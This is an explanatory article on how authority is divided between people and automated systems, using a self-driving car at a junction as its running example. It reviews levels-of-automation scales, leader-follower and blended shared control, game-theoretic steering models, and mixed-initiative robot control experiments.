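# Authority allocation between humans and automated systems: leader-follower designs, mixed initiative and decision deadlines

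## What does it mean for a person or a machine to have authority over a decision?

Authority allocation is the part of automation design that determines whose choice takes effect when a person and a machine can both act on the same task. Examples include the arrangements between pilots and autopilots and between drivers and driver-assistance systems. These arrangements matter mainly when the person and the machine disagree. Engineers and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, have been describing and designing them since at least the 1970s. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a boss approves whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes.

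An automated car is approaching a junction. The passenger wants to turn left, along the road she always uses. The car's route planner, which receives traffic data from other vehicles, has computed that going straight on is quicker. The car has to be in one lane or the other within 12 seconds.

Authority is the right, assigned by design, rule or law, to act or decide in a shared task. *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making* (Rothfuß, 2022), a doctoral thesis in control engineering from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, treats authority as a ranking, in which the actions of a side with little authority take effect only if the side with more has broken down or has already reached its goal. For example, if a manufacturer has programmed a car so that a passenger's route request always overrides the route planner, the passenger has authority over the choice of route.

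Ability is how far a side could do the task alone, whatever its rights. The car has nearly all of it, since it can drive either road unaided, while the passenger may have no licence and no steering wheel. Rothfuß's crude measure of ability ignores how well or efficiently a side does the task, and it allows for tasks that neither side could finish alone. Knowing which road to take is a separate ability, and each side has part of it at the junction. The planner has data on the queue two kilometres ahead, and the passenger can see the van unloading across the lane.

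Responsibility means having to answer for the outcome. Rothfuß mentions in a footnote that it is related to authority but involves liability, and leaves it out of the thesis, which is technical. Responsibility can fall on someone who took no part in the decision. If the car goes straight on and hits a cyclist, the claim may be made against the manufacturer, or against an owner who was at home.

The remaining sense of authority is effective control, meaning which side's choice takes effect when the two differ. If the passenger spends her 12 seconds looking for the right menu, the car follows the planner's route straight on, even though she had the right to choose.

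### Formal and real authority

The gap between holding a right and getting one's way has a worked-out theory in economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a boss and a subordinate have to pick one project from several that look alike until somebody investigates. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*, and each pays for the effort. The boss's favourite project brings her a profit *B*. The subordinate's favourite brings her only *αB* on average, where *α*, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how closely their interests run together. If the boss holds the formal authority, her expected payoff is

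*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − the cost of her own investigation.

The term *E·B* covers the cases in which the superior knows the facts and chooses the option she prefers. The middle term covers the cases in which only the subordinate knows them. She then approves his proposal because choosing without the facts could leave her with a much worse option, so he has real authority without the formal right to decide.

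In an example with invented figures, a passenger takes the role of the boss and a route planner that of the subordinate. The passenger manages to check the traffic at three in ten junctions, and the planner has a good route ready at nine in ten. The planner's suggestion then takes effect unchecked at 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of junctions, even though the passenger keeps the right to decide at every junction.

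Improving the route planner raises its share of the decisions further, even if nobody changes the rules. In the model, the boss keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − *αe*)*B*, her expected gain from knowing. That gain is smaller when the subordinate is better informed (higher *e*) or more like-minded (higher *α*), so she investigates less.

Aghion and Tirole also consider the effect of urgency. When the boss can start checking only after the proposal arrives, she stops checking sooner if the time horizon is shorter, and if it is short enough she approves without checking. Their derivation assumes that delay costs money at every moment, whereas waiting does the passenger no harm until the 12 seconds are up. The conclusion probably still holds for the passenger, because her chance of finding out about the traffic grows with the time she has.

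The analogy is loose in other ways too. If neither side in the model knows anything, they do nothing and lose nothing, but a moving car will do something at the junction, so the designer needs a rule for that case. A good part of the theory is also about motivation, since a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts in less work. This doesn't apply to a route planner, which computes its route regardless, but the part of the theory about information does carry over.

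Authority also bears on responsibility. Aghion and Tirole describe a legal view that a principal with the power to intervene should be liable for an agent who cannot pay the damages. They also describe a newer view, gaining support when they wrote, that liability should depend on real authority, so that a parent company with few subsidiaries is liable for more than one with too many to oversee closely. Both views concern firms, but if applied to the car, the older one would hold the passenger responsible, since she could have intervened and software has no money. The newer one would hold her less responsible if she never had a fair chance to check.

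### The ten-step scale

Engineers have more often described the division of work with a single number, the level of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does by itself. The best-known version comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The scale has ten steps, paraphrased here with the junction alongside.

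| Step | Division of work | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole task. | The passenger finds the way and drives. |
| 2 | The computer lists the options. | A screen shows "left" and "straight on". |
| 3 | The computer lists the options and suggests one. | The screen marks "straight on" as quicker. |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human does it or does not. | The screen shows only "straight on"; she still drives. |
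| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. | The car goes straight on if she taps "yes". |
| 6 | The computer selects an action, announces it, and carries it out unless the human stops it in time. | The car goes straight on in 12 seconds unless she taps "no". |
| 7 | The computer does the whole task and always reports what it did. | The car goes straight on and tells her so. |
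| 8 | The computer does the whole task and reports only if the human asks. | She learns of the choice if she asks. |
| 9 | The computer does the whole task and decides whether to report. | She may or may not hear of it. |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to act at all, and whether to report. | The car picks the road, and she has no say. |

At step 6, the machine carries out an action unless a person stops it within a limited time, called the veto window. The 1978 wording gave the person plenty of time to do this. A widely cited revision, which Sheridan published with two co-authors in 2000, allows only a restricted time, and the difference matters when a person has 12 seconds to respond.

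At step 5, the planner's choice goes ahead only if the passenger approves it, while at step 6 it goes ahead unless she vetoes it before a deadline. She can refuse at both steps, so her formal right is much the same, but a distracted passenger keeps effective control at step 5 and loses it at step 6 once the deadline passes.

Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, object that scales of this kind do not let roles change within a level, have too few levels to match the variety of situations in a real mission, and give no rules for moving between levels. Another problem is that the ten steps measure more than one thing. Steps 2 to 4 differ in how much of the thinking the machine does, steps 5 and 6 in what it may do without human approval, and steps 7 to 9 in what it must tell the human. Rothfuß remarks that definitions of level usually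 start from a machine's ability but end up tied to authority, because nobody will permit a machine to work beyond the highest level it can manage. A machine may still be given less authority than it could handle, as when a car that could run at step 10 is sold at step 3.

The classic discussion of why designers keep people in the decision is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argues that people stay partly by default, because a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to eliminate them still leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Automating some modes of operation may also cost more than the product is worth. She adds that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

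The work left to the operator is hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. The operator's skills also decay through disuse, so the person who has to take over in a crisis may be out of practice. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that the job cannot go to a novice, who would not know what to look for. Bainbridge also calls it impossible for a person to check a computer's decisions as they happen when the computer decides faster and on more variables than a person can.

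Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Anyone who has to act quickly without that preparation acts on minimum information, as does a passenger who looks up from her book with 12 seconds left to choose a road. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wanted them not to build the plant. The choice of road is less serious, and the right road depends partly on what the passenger wants, since she may simply like the one by the river. A plant operator, by contrast, is there to keep the process right.

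### Steering together and deciding together

In shared control, a person and a machine act on a system at the same time and the system combines their inputs, as when a driver and a lane-keeping assistant turn the same steering wheel. In traded control, only one of them acts at a time, and control passes between them. Writers use these terms inconsistently, especially "shared control", which Rothfuß finds defined in many slightly different ways across medical technology, driver assistance and robotics.

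For the junction, it matters more which part of the task the two sides are working on. Rothfuß splits a task into four levels: listing the possible manoeuvres, choosing one, planning a path for it, and moving the controls. Most existing cooperative systems work near the bottom of that list, through steering wheels and joysticks, where the two sides can usually compromise. If the driver pushes the wheel one way and the assistant pushes slightly less hard the other way, the car drifts a little towards the driver's side. But if one side chooses to turn left and the other chooses to go straight on, one has to give way, because a path halfway between the two would hit the kerb.

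The channel of communication also differs. Rothfuß notes that a force on the wheel carries little information and that the side that feels it has to work out what it means. A driver can feel the assistant resisting, but not that there is a queue beyond the bridge. A screen or a voice can give the reason, but the passenger needs time to take it in. That time is short because, at Rothfuß's decision level, the two sides have to choose before the current manoeuvre ends.

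### From human leader to automation leader

Rothfuß arranges the ways to divide authority between a human and a machine along a line. At one end the human leads, as with most driver assistance, where the law usually gives the person priority. At the other end the machine leads, which is rarer. His example is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. In the middle the two have equal authority, so neither side's choice has priority. Rothfuß calls such a pair "emancipated" and finds examples in fuel-saving driver assistants and remotely operated mobile robots. Authority can also shift along the line while the system is running, for example when a highly automated car hands over to its driver.

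Rothfuß argues for equal authority because a leader can overrule a partner who knows something useful. If the passenger leads, the planner's data on the queue may go unused, and if the planner leads, so may what she can see through the windscreen, even if dirt has blocked the car's sensors. Equal authority should let both kinds of information influence the decision. He argues this only for partners who are about equally good at deciding, and he concedes that they may never agree if neither yields.

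"Equal" authority can also mean two different things. Tessier and Dehais say that one side has authority over a resource if it can control that resource at the other's expense, and they grade this control by strength. Access lets a side use the resource, pre-emption lets it take the resource from the other side, and a control guarantee means that the other side cannot take it back. Two sides that both have only access are equal, and each must wait for the other to release the resource. Two sides that can both pre-empt are also equal, but they can take control from each other indefinitely, which Tessier and Dehais consider inefficient or even dangerous. At the junction, two sides with only access could wait for each other until the car reached the lane markings with no route selected. If both could pre-empt and kept taking control back, the indicator would go on and off for 12 seconds.

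Rothfuß adds to his definition the proviso that equal authority does not affect the general requirement that humans be able to switch the machine off. One way to make sense of this is to separate the allocation of authority during operation from the fixed limits on that allocation, where humans retain the override. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in its classification of 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. On this reading, the passenger and the planner could decide as equals whether to turn left or go straight on, although only the passenger could switch the planner off.

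Someone who can end the bargaining whenever she dislikes its direction is not clearly an equal in it, since the planner cannot do the same. People do use such switches. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Whether the off switch defeats equality altogether depends a good deal on what she would lose by pressing it. If a passenger presses it in a moving car with no steering wheel, 12 seconds from a junction, she may end up on neither road.

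## How do leader-follower designs decide who leads?

In a leader-follower design, the leader's choice overrides the follower's when the two conflict. A designer can make either the person or the machine the permanent leader, or write a rule that moves the role between them while the system runs. Under such a rule, whether the driver or the car chooses the road at the junction depends on something the car measures, such as how reliable its traffic data are.

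### Fixed leaders

Most designs put the human in charge. Among the few cooperative systems that deal with decisions, Rothfuß finds that the vast majority leave the human as the only decision maker or add a support system whose advice the human may ignore. Some designs let the machine decide, but only when its decision agrees with the human's. This may save the human work, but the human still decides whenever the two disagree.

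In electronic stability control, the machine leads. It compares where the driver is steering with how the car is actually turning, and it brakes without the driver's approval when the two differ, because a skid develops too fast for her to approve anything. She seldom has a reason to object, since the machine controls only the brakes and uses them to bring the car back to the course she is steering. A planner that led over the choice of road would overrule her about where to go.

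The main weakness of any fixed leader is that it can ignore a follower who knows more. Rothfuß adds that a human leader may get too little information to decide well, or more than they can process. The usual response is to let the role shift to whichever side is better placed at the moment, which works only as well as the signals that trigger the shift. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) lists signals that such systems use: how critical the task is, confidence, workload and the user's inferred ability.

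### Blending two commands

When both sides give continuous commands, such as a speed or a steering angle, a designer can shift the lead by degrees. The usual formula is

*u* = *a*·*u*_machine + (1 − *a*)·*u*_human

where *u* is the command the system carries out and *a*, a number from 0 to 1, is the machine's share. At *a* = 0 the human has full control. If the two push equally hard in opposite directions, the side with more than half the share sets the direction. With *a* = 0.7, for example, the machine's push of +1 and the human's push of −1 combine to +0.4.

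Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation*, use this formula to steer a four-millimetre magnetic robot through a printed model of branching blood vessels. The operator moves two magnets, one with each hand, and the machine has a separate share of control over each. A neural network sets the shares from microscope images, the force of the operator's grip and the distance to the vessel wall. Wang and colleagues trained it on 5,000 video frames that three researchers had scored for how much authority the machine should have. The machine's share cannot exceed 0.9, so the operator keeps at least 0.1.

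When the machine's share of the command is at its cap, the operator's remaining tenth is too small to veto a movement. If she pushes back as hard as the machine pushes forward, the magnet still moves the machine's way at 80% of full strength. To regain the lead she has to reduce the machine's share, and the grip sensors are meant to detect that intention. But the three researchers scored the frames by the robot's place on the route, the nearest fork, the curve of the path and how much of the view was blocked. They did not include grip, so it's unclear whether squeezing harder reliably returns control.

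Eight people tried four ways of controlling the robot on three routes.

| Control method | Time (s) | Wall contacts | Workload (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 22.5 | 2.24 | 6.73 |
| Machine's share fixed at 0.5 | 21.6 | 1.92 | 5.81 |
| Share of 0.7, then 0 within 5 mm of the goal | 19.4 | 1.65 | 5.04 |
| Share set by the network | 13.7 | 0.45 | 3.23 |

These differences are large for a small study, but the network was trained on recordings of the same vessel model, so its advantage may shrink in other vessels.

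Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, set the share by the robot's confidence and its distance from the goal. Their robot arm, meant for people with motor impairments, estimates from the user's joystick movements which object she wants. Her share follows the rule

user's share = 0.6 − 0.4 × (confidence factor) × (closeness factor).

The confidence factor is 0 until the robot's confidence about the goal reaches 60%, then rises to 1 at 100%. The closeness factor rises from 0 to 1 as the arm approaches the object. In the simulated version of the task, when confidence is 90% and the arm is halfway to the object, both factors are 0.75 and the user's share of control is 0.375. That share never falls below 0.2 while the user is using the joystick. If the user lets go, the robot takes full control.

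Under this rule, a user who changes her mind and wants neither object couldn't stop the robot with the joystick alone. Once her share of control is below a half, pushing back at full speed only slows the robot, and letting go gives it full control. Pushing towards a different object on the robot's list would lower its confidence and raise her share again, but the robot considers only the listed objects, and backing away from all of them would have little effect on its confidence.

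Liu and colleagues tested whether the robot should move in a way that makes its guess about the user's goal obvious. They ran a simulation with 20 people and two objects close together. When the robot took the shortest path, participants felt halfway through that it had understood them in 38% of trials. When it exaggerated its direction, they felt this in 96% or 99% of trials, depending on the degree of exaggeration. With a real arm and 15 people, the exaggerated motion reduced users' joystick effort by 27% but lengthened the task from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Both kinds of motion used the same rule for dividing control, so the study does not show whether that rule is good. It also did not test a robot that was confident but wrong, in which case a rule based on confidence gives the lead to the wrong side.

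### Dividing whole jobs

Blending doesn't work at the junction, where there is no road between left and straight on, or at a workbench, where either the person or the robot picks up the screwdriver. A rule has to assign whole tasks in these cases. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) lets the person do whichever tasks she likes and has the robot choose from the rest. A camera tracks her hands, and a language model converts her spoken preferences into numbers.

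For each job the robot multiplies several factors into a cost, and it picks the job with the lowest cost above zero. A zero rules the job out. The main factors are:

- 0 if she is handling an object that the job involves, or one that goes with it
- 0.01 if she asked the robot to do the job, and 100 if she said she would do it herself
- 0.001 if she has done the job wrongly
- a number up to 1 that is lower for objects further from her hand.

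Suppose she says she will put the wrench in the drawer. The wrench job then has a cost of 100 and the screwdriver job at most 1, so the robot takes the screwdriver. If she puts the wrench away wrongly, the cost of the wrench job drops to 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 before the adjustment for distance, and the robot will usually correct her before starting a job that nobody has claimed. The robot would also take the job she had reserved if it had no lower-cost job to do, because a cost of 100 is still above zero, unless she was already handling the wrench or the drawer.

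The person therefore leads as long as her hands are on the work. Merlo and colleagues tested the system with 14 participants and report that it made collaboration engaging without increasing perceived workload. The robot detects mistakes by comparing the person's actions with a reference stored with the task, so it cannot distinguish a good reason for departing from the reference from a slip. Fixed-leader designs have the same weakness, though here it affects only a small part of a flexible design.

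### Moving first in a steering game

When a driver and an automated system both steer, each may start to compensate for the other. Engineers model this interaction with game theory. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020), a review, dates such models from 2011. In a Nash game, both sides choose at once, and each choice is the best response to the other. In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, commits first, knowing how the follower will respond. The review notes that either the driver or the automation can be the leader.

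A small example with invented figures shows the difference. The human wants the car at position +1 and the machine wants it at −1. They steer with efforts *h* and *m*, and the car ends up at *x* = *h* + *m*. Each side's cost is its squared distance from its target plus its squared effort:

human: (*x* − 1)² + *h*²  machine: (*x* + 1)² + *m*²

The human's cost is lowest at *h* = (1 − *m*)/2 for any given *m*, and the machine's cost is lowest at *m* = −(1 + *h*)/2 for any given *h*. Both equations hold in a Nash equilibrium, so *h* = 1 and *m* = −1. The car stays at 0, and each side's cost is 2.

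When the human leads, she knows that the machine will cancel half of any steering she adds, so she can work out that the car will end up at *x* = (*h* − 1)/2. Her cost is then ((*h* − 3)/2)² + *h*², which is lowest at *h* = 0.6. The machine then steers by −0.8, and the car ends up at −0.2. The table adds other arrangements for comparison.

| Arrangement | *h* | *m* | Position *x* | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
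|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash play | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Human leads | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.28 |
| Machine leads | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.28 | 1.8 |
| Each ignores the other | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Both minimise their joint cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine inactive | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |

By leading, the human lowers her cost from 2 to 1.8, because she saves effort on steering that the machine would cancel anyway. But the car ends up on the machine's side of the road, and the machine's cost falls by more than hers. Each side does better by following than by leading. If the human had the final say, she could switch off the machine's steering, and the car would go to 0.5 at a cost to her of 0.5. She would stop short of +1 only because steering takes effort. A Stackelberg leader therefore moves first but doesn't have the final say, whereas in a leader-follower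 design the leader's choice overrides the follower's.

Na and Cole, in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction* (2015), found the same pattern in a more realistic simulation. A pedestrian runs in front of a car travelling at 72 km/h. The collision-avoidance system, which can add its own angle to the driver's steering, steers left while the driver steers right. When both gave equal weight to following their own paths, Nash play kept the car on the central line, and both steered harder than if each had ignored the other. When the driver led, the car ran closer to the system's path.

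When the two shared a goal, neither steered, and the car went straight ahead, presumably into the pedestrian, because averaging two sensible swerves cancelled them out.

Na and Cole also simulated a driver who kept adding steering for as long as the car was off her path. The car ended up on her path under every arrangement, including the one in which she led. The machine's controller was not built to do the same, so the two sides were not evenly matched.

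Evidence from real drivers covers only part of the theory. Na and Cole (2021), in *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior*, fitted the Nash model to the steering of six people in a driving simulator and found that it did better than the classic model of a driver. Na and Cole (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model*, found that the Nash model was significantly better for three of six drivers and did equally well for the other three. So some people seem to adjust to what the machine is doing. Neither paper reports fitting the leader-follower model to measured steering, and it remains open whether drivers think ahead as a Stackelberg leader would.

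### Games about who has control

In the steering game, both sides act throughout. Banik and Hovakimyan instead model traded control, in which only one side acts at a time, and ask when control should change hands (*Flip Co-op*, 2025; *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, 2026).

The game's state combines the physical state, such as a drone's height and speed, with a label for who is in control. At every step, each side can stay idle or act to change the label, and the result depends on who has control at the time.

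| In control now | Only the human acts | Only the machine acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human keeps control | Human keeps control | Machine gets control |
| Machine | Human gets control with probability *p* | Machine keeps control | Human gets control |

These rules give priority to the human, who can take control from the machine with some probability. The machine can never take control from her, and it can't hand control to her when she is idle. If a passenger is asleep, for example, the machine keeps control of the car even if it tries to hand over.

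Banik and Hovakimyan call *p* the human's override propensity, or how likely she is to step in when the machine has not asked her to. It is higher for an alert operator than for a tired or trusting one. In the equations, however, *p* is the probability that an override attempt succeeds, because she incurs a penalty for the attempt whether or not it succeeds.

Acting has a cost *H* for the human, which represents the effort of turning her attention to the task and the risk of the changeover. Acting has a cost *A* for the machine. There is also a running cost that depends on the physical state and on who is in control. Both sides try to minimize the same total cost, so their goals don't conflict in the basic model.

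Suppose the machine is in control, and let *D* be the expected future cost of leaving it there minus the expected future cost with the human in control. If *D* is positive, the team would do better with her in charge, before counting the cost of switching. Compared with both staying idle, the other two sensible options change the expected cost as follows:

- The human acts alone: *H* − *p*·*D*
- Both act, a coordinated handover: *H* + *A* − *D*

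Taking control alone is better than doing nothing once *D* exceeds *H*/*p*, and a coordinated handover is better than taking control alone once *D* exceeds *A*/(1 − *p*). In the 2026 test, *H* is 0.3 and *A* is 0.2 (both are scaled by the drone's squared distance from its target state, which doesn't affect the comparison). An alert operator with *p* = 0.7 should therefore leave the machine alone when *D* is below 0.43, take control alone when it is between 0.43 and 0.67, and agree a handover when it is higher.

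The middle range exists only if *H*/*p* is no greater than *A*/(1 − *p*), which means *p* ≥ *H*/(*H* + *A*), or 0.6 with these figures. Below that, trying alone fails too often to be worth the effort. Comparing the options directly then gives a single threshold that does not depend on *p*, with a coordinated handover preferred once *D* exceeds *H* + *A* = 0.5. The condition printed in the two papers still contains *p* in this case, so the direct comparison is safer to use.

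When the human has control, the machine takes over, by agreement, once that would save more than *H* + *A*. Because of the switching costs, whoever has control keeps it when the two options are nearly equal. This prevents the endless exchange of control that Tessier and Dehais feared when both sides can pre-empt each other.

Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating *p* by counting how often an operator overrides the machine when she has the chance. If *p* falls below the threshold, they would alert her or make switching easier. If it stays above, they suggest that she may be intervening too much and that the designers could build up her trust in the machine. This second suggestion is risky because an operator who overrides often may have seen the van in the lane, and trusting the machine more would then make the team perform worse.

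#### What the tests found

The 2025 paper gives a 30-step example in which the human corrects errors faster than the machine but at a higher running cost. With *p* = 0.4, the machine keeps control once it has it. With *p* = 0.55, the two pass control to the human early on and back to the machine near the end. With *p* = 0.7, the human takes control at the start. The switching costs are 0.35 and 0.2, which put the threshold at about 0.64. Both 0.4 and 0.55 are below that, so the direct comparison should give the same plan for each, and the difference probably comes from the printed condition. Banik and Hovakimyan also simulated a car on a road with one bend. Depending on the costs they chose, either the machine or the human drove most of the way.

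The 2026 paper compares costs. A simulated drone has three seconds to descend to a target height, and the simulated human's *p* is 0.3 at first, 0.7 during most of the descent and 0.4 near the end. Averaged over 1,000 random starting states, the results were:

| Rule for who has control | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching game | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
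| Always the human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always the machine | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human whenever the error exceeds a set limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

The switching game had a 6% lower cost than a permanent human leader and an 11% lower cost than a permanent machine leader. (In their conclusion, Banik and Hovakimyan give 35% and 47%, which do not match these results.) In the last row, a rule that reacted to error alone did worse than never switching, which is the more useful warning for designers. However, they tried only one error limit, and a better-chosen one might have done less badly.

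Both tests used a second controller with different settings in place of a human, and the switching game was given the value of *p* in advance. The 6% gain from shifting the leader was therefore achieved with the correct values in the rule, and it would probably be smaller with an operator whose attention the system had to estimate.

#### When the two sides want different things

A shared cost suits a drone that has to reach a given height, but it suits the junction less well because the passenger may prefer the road by the river. The 2025 paper therefore includes a version in which each side has its own costs. Banik and Hovakimyan suspect that *p* falls below 1 only because the two sides' aims differ, so in this version they set *p* to 1 and represent the difference in the costs.

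One way to keep the problem solvable is to find a single function that tracks both sides' incentives. When the human is in control, such a function exists only if both sides agree on how much better or worse things would be with the machine in charge, though they may disagree about much else. At the junction, the two sides value that change differently. The passenger thinks she would lose a pleasant drive by handing the choice to the planner, while the planner computes that doing so would save four minutes.

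Even with a shared goal, someone has to supply *D*. *Shared Autonomy*, Banik and Hovakimyan's short description of a demonstration, proposes learning the expected costs from past interaction and extends the idea to AI assistants and to taking turns in conversation. It reports that the learned rules outperformed fixed leaders in preliminary results, but gives no figures.

A learned estimate still depends on what the system has observed. If the planner has no data on the van blocking the lane, it will underestimate the value of letting the passenger lead when she knows more than it does, and the roles will not change. One way to avoid this is to let her take control without waiting for the estimate. Some teleoperated robots allow either the operator or the robot to do this.

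## How do mixed-initiative systems let either side take control?

A mixed-initiative system lets either the person or the machine start a change in who controls the task. Tessier and Dehais contrast this with adaptive autonomy, in which only the machine can start the change, and adjustable autonomy, in which only the person can. Under adaptive autonomy, the passenger could not take the choice of road from a planner that had no data on the van. Under adjustable autonomy, the planner could not start a change while she read her book. Mixed initiative avoids both problems, but it lets each side undo what the other has just done.

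An early version of the idea comes from research on conversation. *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue* describes how control passes between speakers, and distinguishes negotiated shifts from those in which one speaker seizes control. Eric Horvitz applied the idea to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was a program that read an email and could offer to put a meeting in the user's calendar. It weighed the probability that the user wanted help against the harm of a wrong guess, and the user could dismiss the offer.

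A wrong guess is more serious when the machine is a moving robot. *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, by Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues at NASA's Johnson Space Center, describes another problem. When a person hands control back, the robot has no record of what she changed or which parts of the task she finished.

### Switching when the robot falls behind

After the Fukushima nuclear accident, operators drove robots through the damaged plant by hand, although the robots had some autonomous functions, because nobody trusted those functions enough. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built a system for such work called EMICS (expert-guided mixed-initiative control switcher). Either EMICS or the operator can switch the robot between teleoperation, in which the operator drives with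 a joypad, and autonomy, in which the robot drives itself to a point the operator has clicked on a map.

EMICS compares the robot's progress with that of an "expert", a route planner that has the map but no information about unexpected obstacles. The error *e* is the speed the planner recommends minus the robot's actual speed towards the goal. Because *e* jumps about, EMICS uses a running average:

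*E* = 0.06·*e* + 0.94·(previous *E*).

The first version changed the mode whenever *E* exceeded 0.07 metres per second. A robot that stops completely has an error of 0.1, so *E* would exceed that threshold after 20 updates. Chiou and colleagues chose these settings by replaying drives from an earlier experiment and finding the values that best reproduced the moments when operators had changed mode themselves. In a pilot test, this version switched far too often.

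The second version sorts the error into small, medium and large, with overlapping boundaries. It switches only if the error is large and the robot is not reversing, since a driver who reverses is probably getting out of trouble. With the published boundaries, "large" begins to outweigh "medium" at about 0.074 metres per second, only slightly above the old limit, so the exception for reversing looks like the bigger change.

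Whoever is driving, the rule switches control to the other side, assuming that side is willing to take over and can do better. An alarm sounds, and a synthetic voice and a screen message announce the new mode. The operator can reverse the switch immediately by pressing a button, but EMICS has to wait a couple of seconds after any switch because its running average restarts.

Chiou and colleagues tested this version twice. In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. Noise in the laser scanner hampered the robot in one area, and picture puzzles distracted the operator in another. In the second, 12 people drove a real robot through offices and a corridor to find hazard signs and toys representing living and dead victims. They then sketched their findings on a floor plan. Workload is a questionnaire score from 0 to 100.

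| Who could change the mode | Simulation: time (s) | Workload | Switches | Real robot: time (s) | Workload | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (teleoperation only) | – | – | – | 366.3 | 38.9 | – |
| Operator only | 418.5 | 43.6 | 10.4 | 327.9 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Machine only | 392.3 | 28.9 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Either | 374.2 | 33.2 | 13.6 | 349.5 | 29.9 | 15.1 |

Mixed initiative was fastest in the simulation, but the comparison was biased towards it. The same people had done the operator-only drives seven months earlier, so they had already practised when they used EMICS. EMICS also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and for four people it made none. It may have helped mainly by letting people look away from the robot. One participant remarked that a neglected robot would at least do something meaningful.

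The order changed with the real robot. Operators who had sole control of the mode were clearly faster than those who could only teleoperate. Operators using mixed initiative fell between the two, but the experiment was too small to show whether they differed from either group.

### The conflict for control

Chiou and colleagues attribute the disappointing result mainly to a "conflict for control". When an operator left the planned route to read a hazard sign, EMICS registered a loss of progress and switched to autonomy, and the robot began to drive away from the sign. The operator pressed a button to take back control, but if she was still at the sign when the error had built up again, EMICS switched back to autonomy. Tessier and Dehais had warned about this kind of endless exchange of control.

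The numbers fit this account. Mixed initiative added six switches per drive, and EMICS made 3.4 of them, about what one would expect if operators reversed most of EMICS's switches. People for whom EMICS switched more often also took longer (a correlation of 0.68). But as Chiou and colleagues point out, this could equally be because EMICS stepped in more for people who were already doing badly.

The operator wanted to read the sign, but the switcher, EMICS, measured progress towards the middle of the room, the goal she had given it earlier. A longer pause between switches would only slow the exchange. Chiou and colleagues instead wanted switchers to consider what the operator is trying to do. A successor, HierEMICS, uses information about the operator's state and intentions and ranks situations by how critical they are. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot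 Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes a simulated comparison with EMICS to test whether this information reduces conflicts and collisions.

The mode can also flip when both sides try to give up control. *A Learning Approach for Extending Human-Robot Collaboration to Manufacturing-Specific Tasks* (Owan, 2019) shows this happening when a person and an automatic controller both try to hand over a robot arm at the same moment. Each hands control back to the other many times a second, and the commands to the arm jump back and forth with each switch.

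### What a conflict does to the operator's attention

An operator who is fighting for control has less attention for everything else. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority management in human-robot systems*, recorded where 14 people looked during such a conflict. Each was steering a ground robot remotely to identify a target when the experimenters faked a low battery, and the robot set off for its base. Three signals indicated this: the battery icon turned orange, the mode label blinked and changed from "manual" to "supervised", and a line of text reported the return to base.

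Ten of the 14 kept trying to identify the target, most of them for the full 50 seconds. Three looked at none of the signals. Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling, which means concentrating so hard on one thing that you miss alarms.

The four people who understood took 6 to 35 seconds, and all of them had looked at the battery icon and at least one other signal. Two others saw the new mode and the text about returning to base but never looked at the battery icon, which showed the reason for the switch, and they didn't work out what was happening. With so few people this is only suggestive, but it favours displays that show the reason for a switch along with the new mode.

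In a second experiment with 12 people, the robot's software removed the video picture that the operator was staring at. For four seconds it showed a message in the same place saying that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. Ten people gave up control immediately. One took 26 seconds and one held on for 50, and both said they had understood but thought there was time before the battery ran out. (Tessier and Dehais, in their later account, count one person fewer in each group: 9 of 13 missed the situation, and 9 of 11 yielded after the message.)

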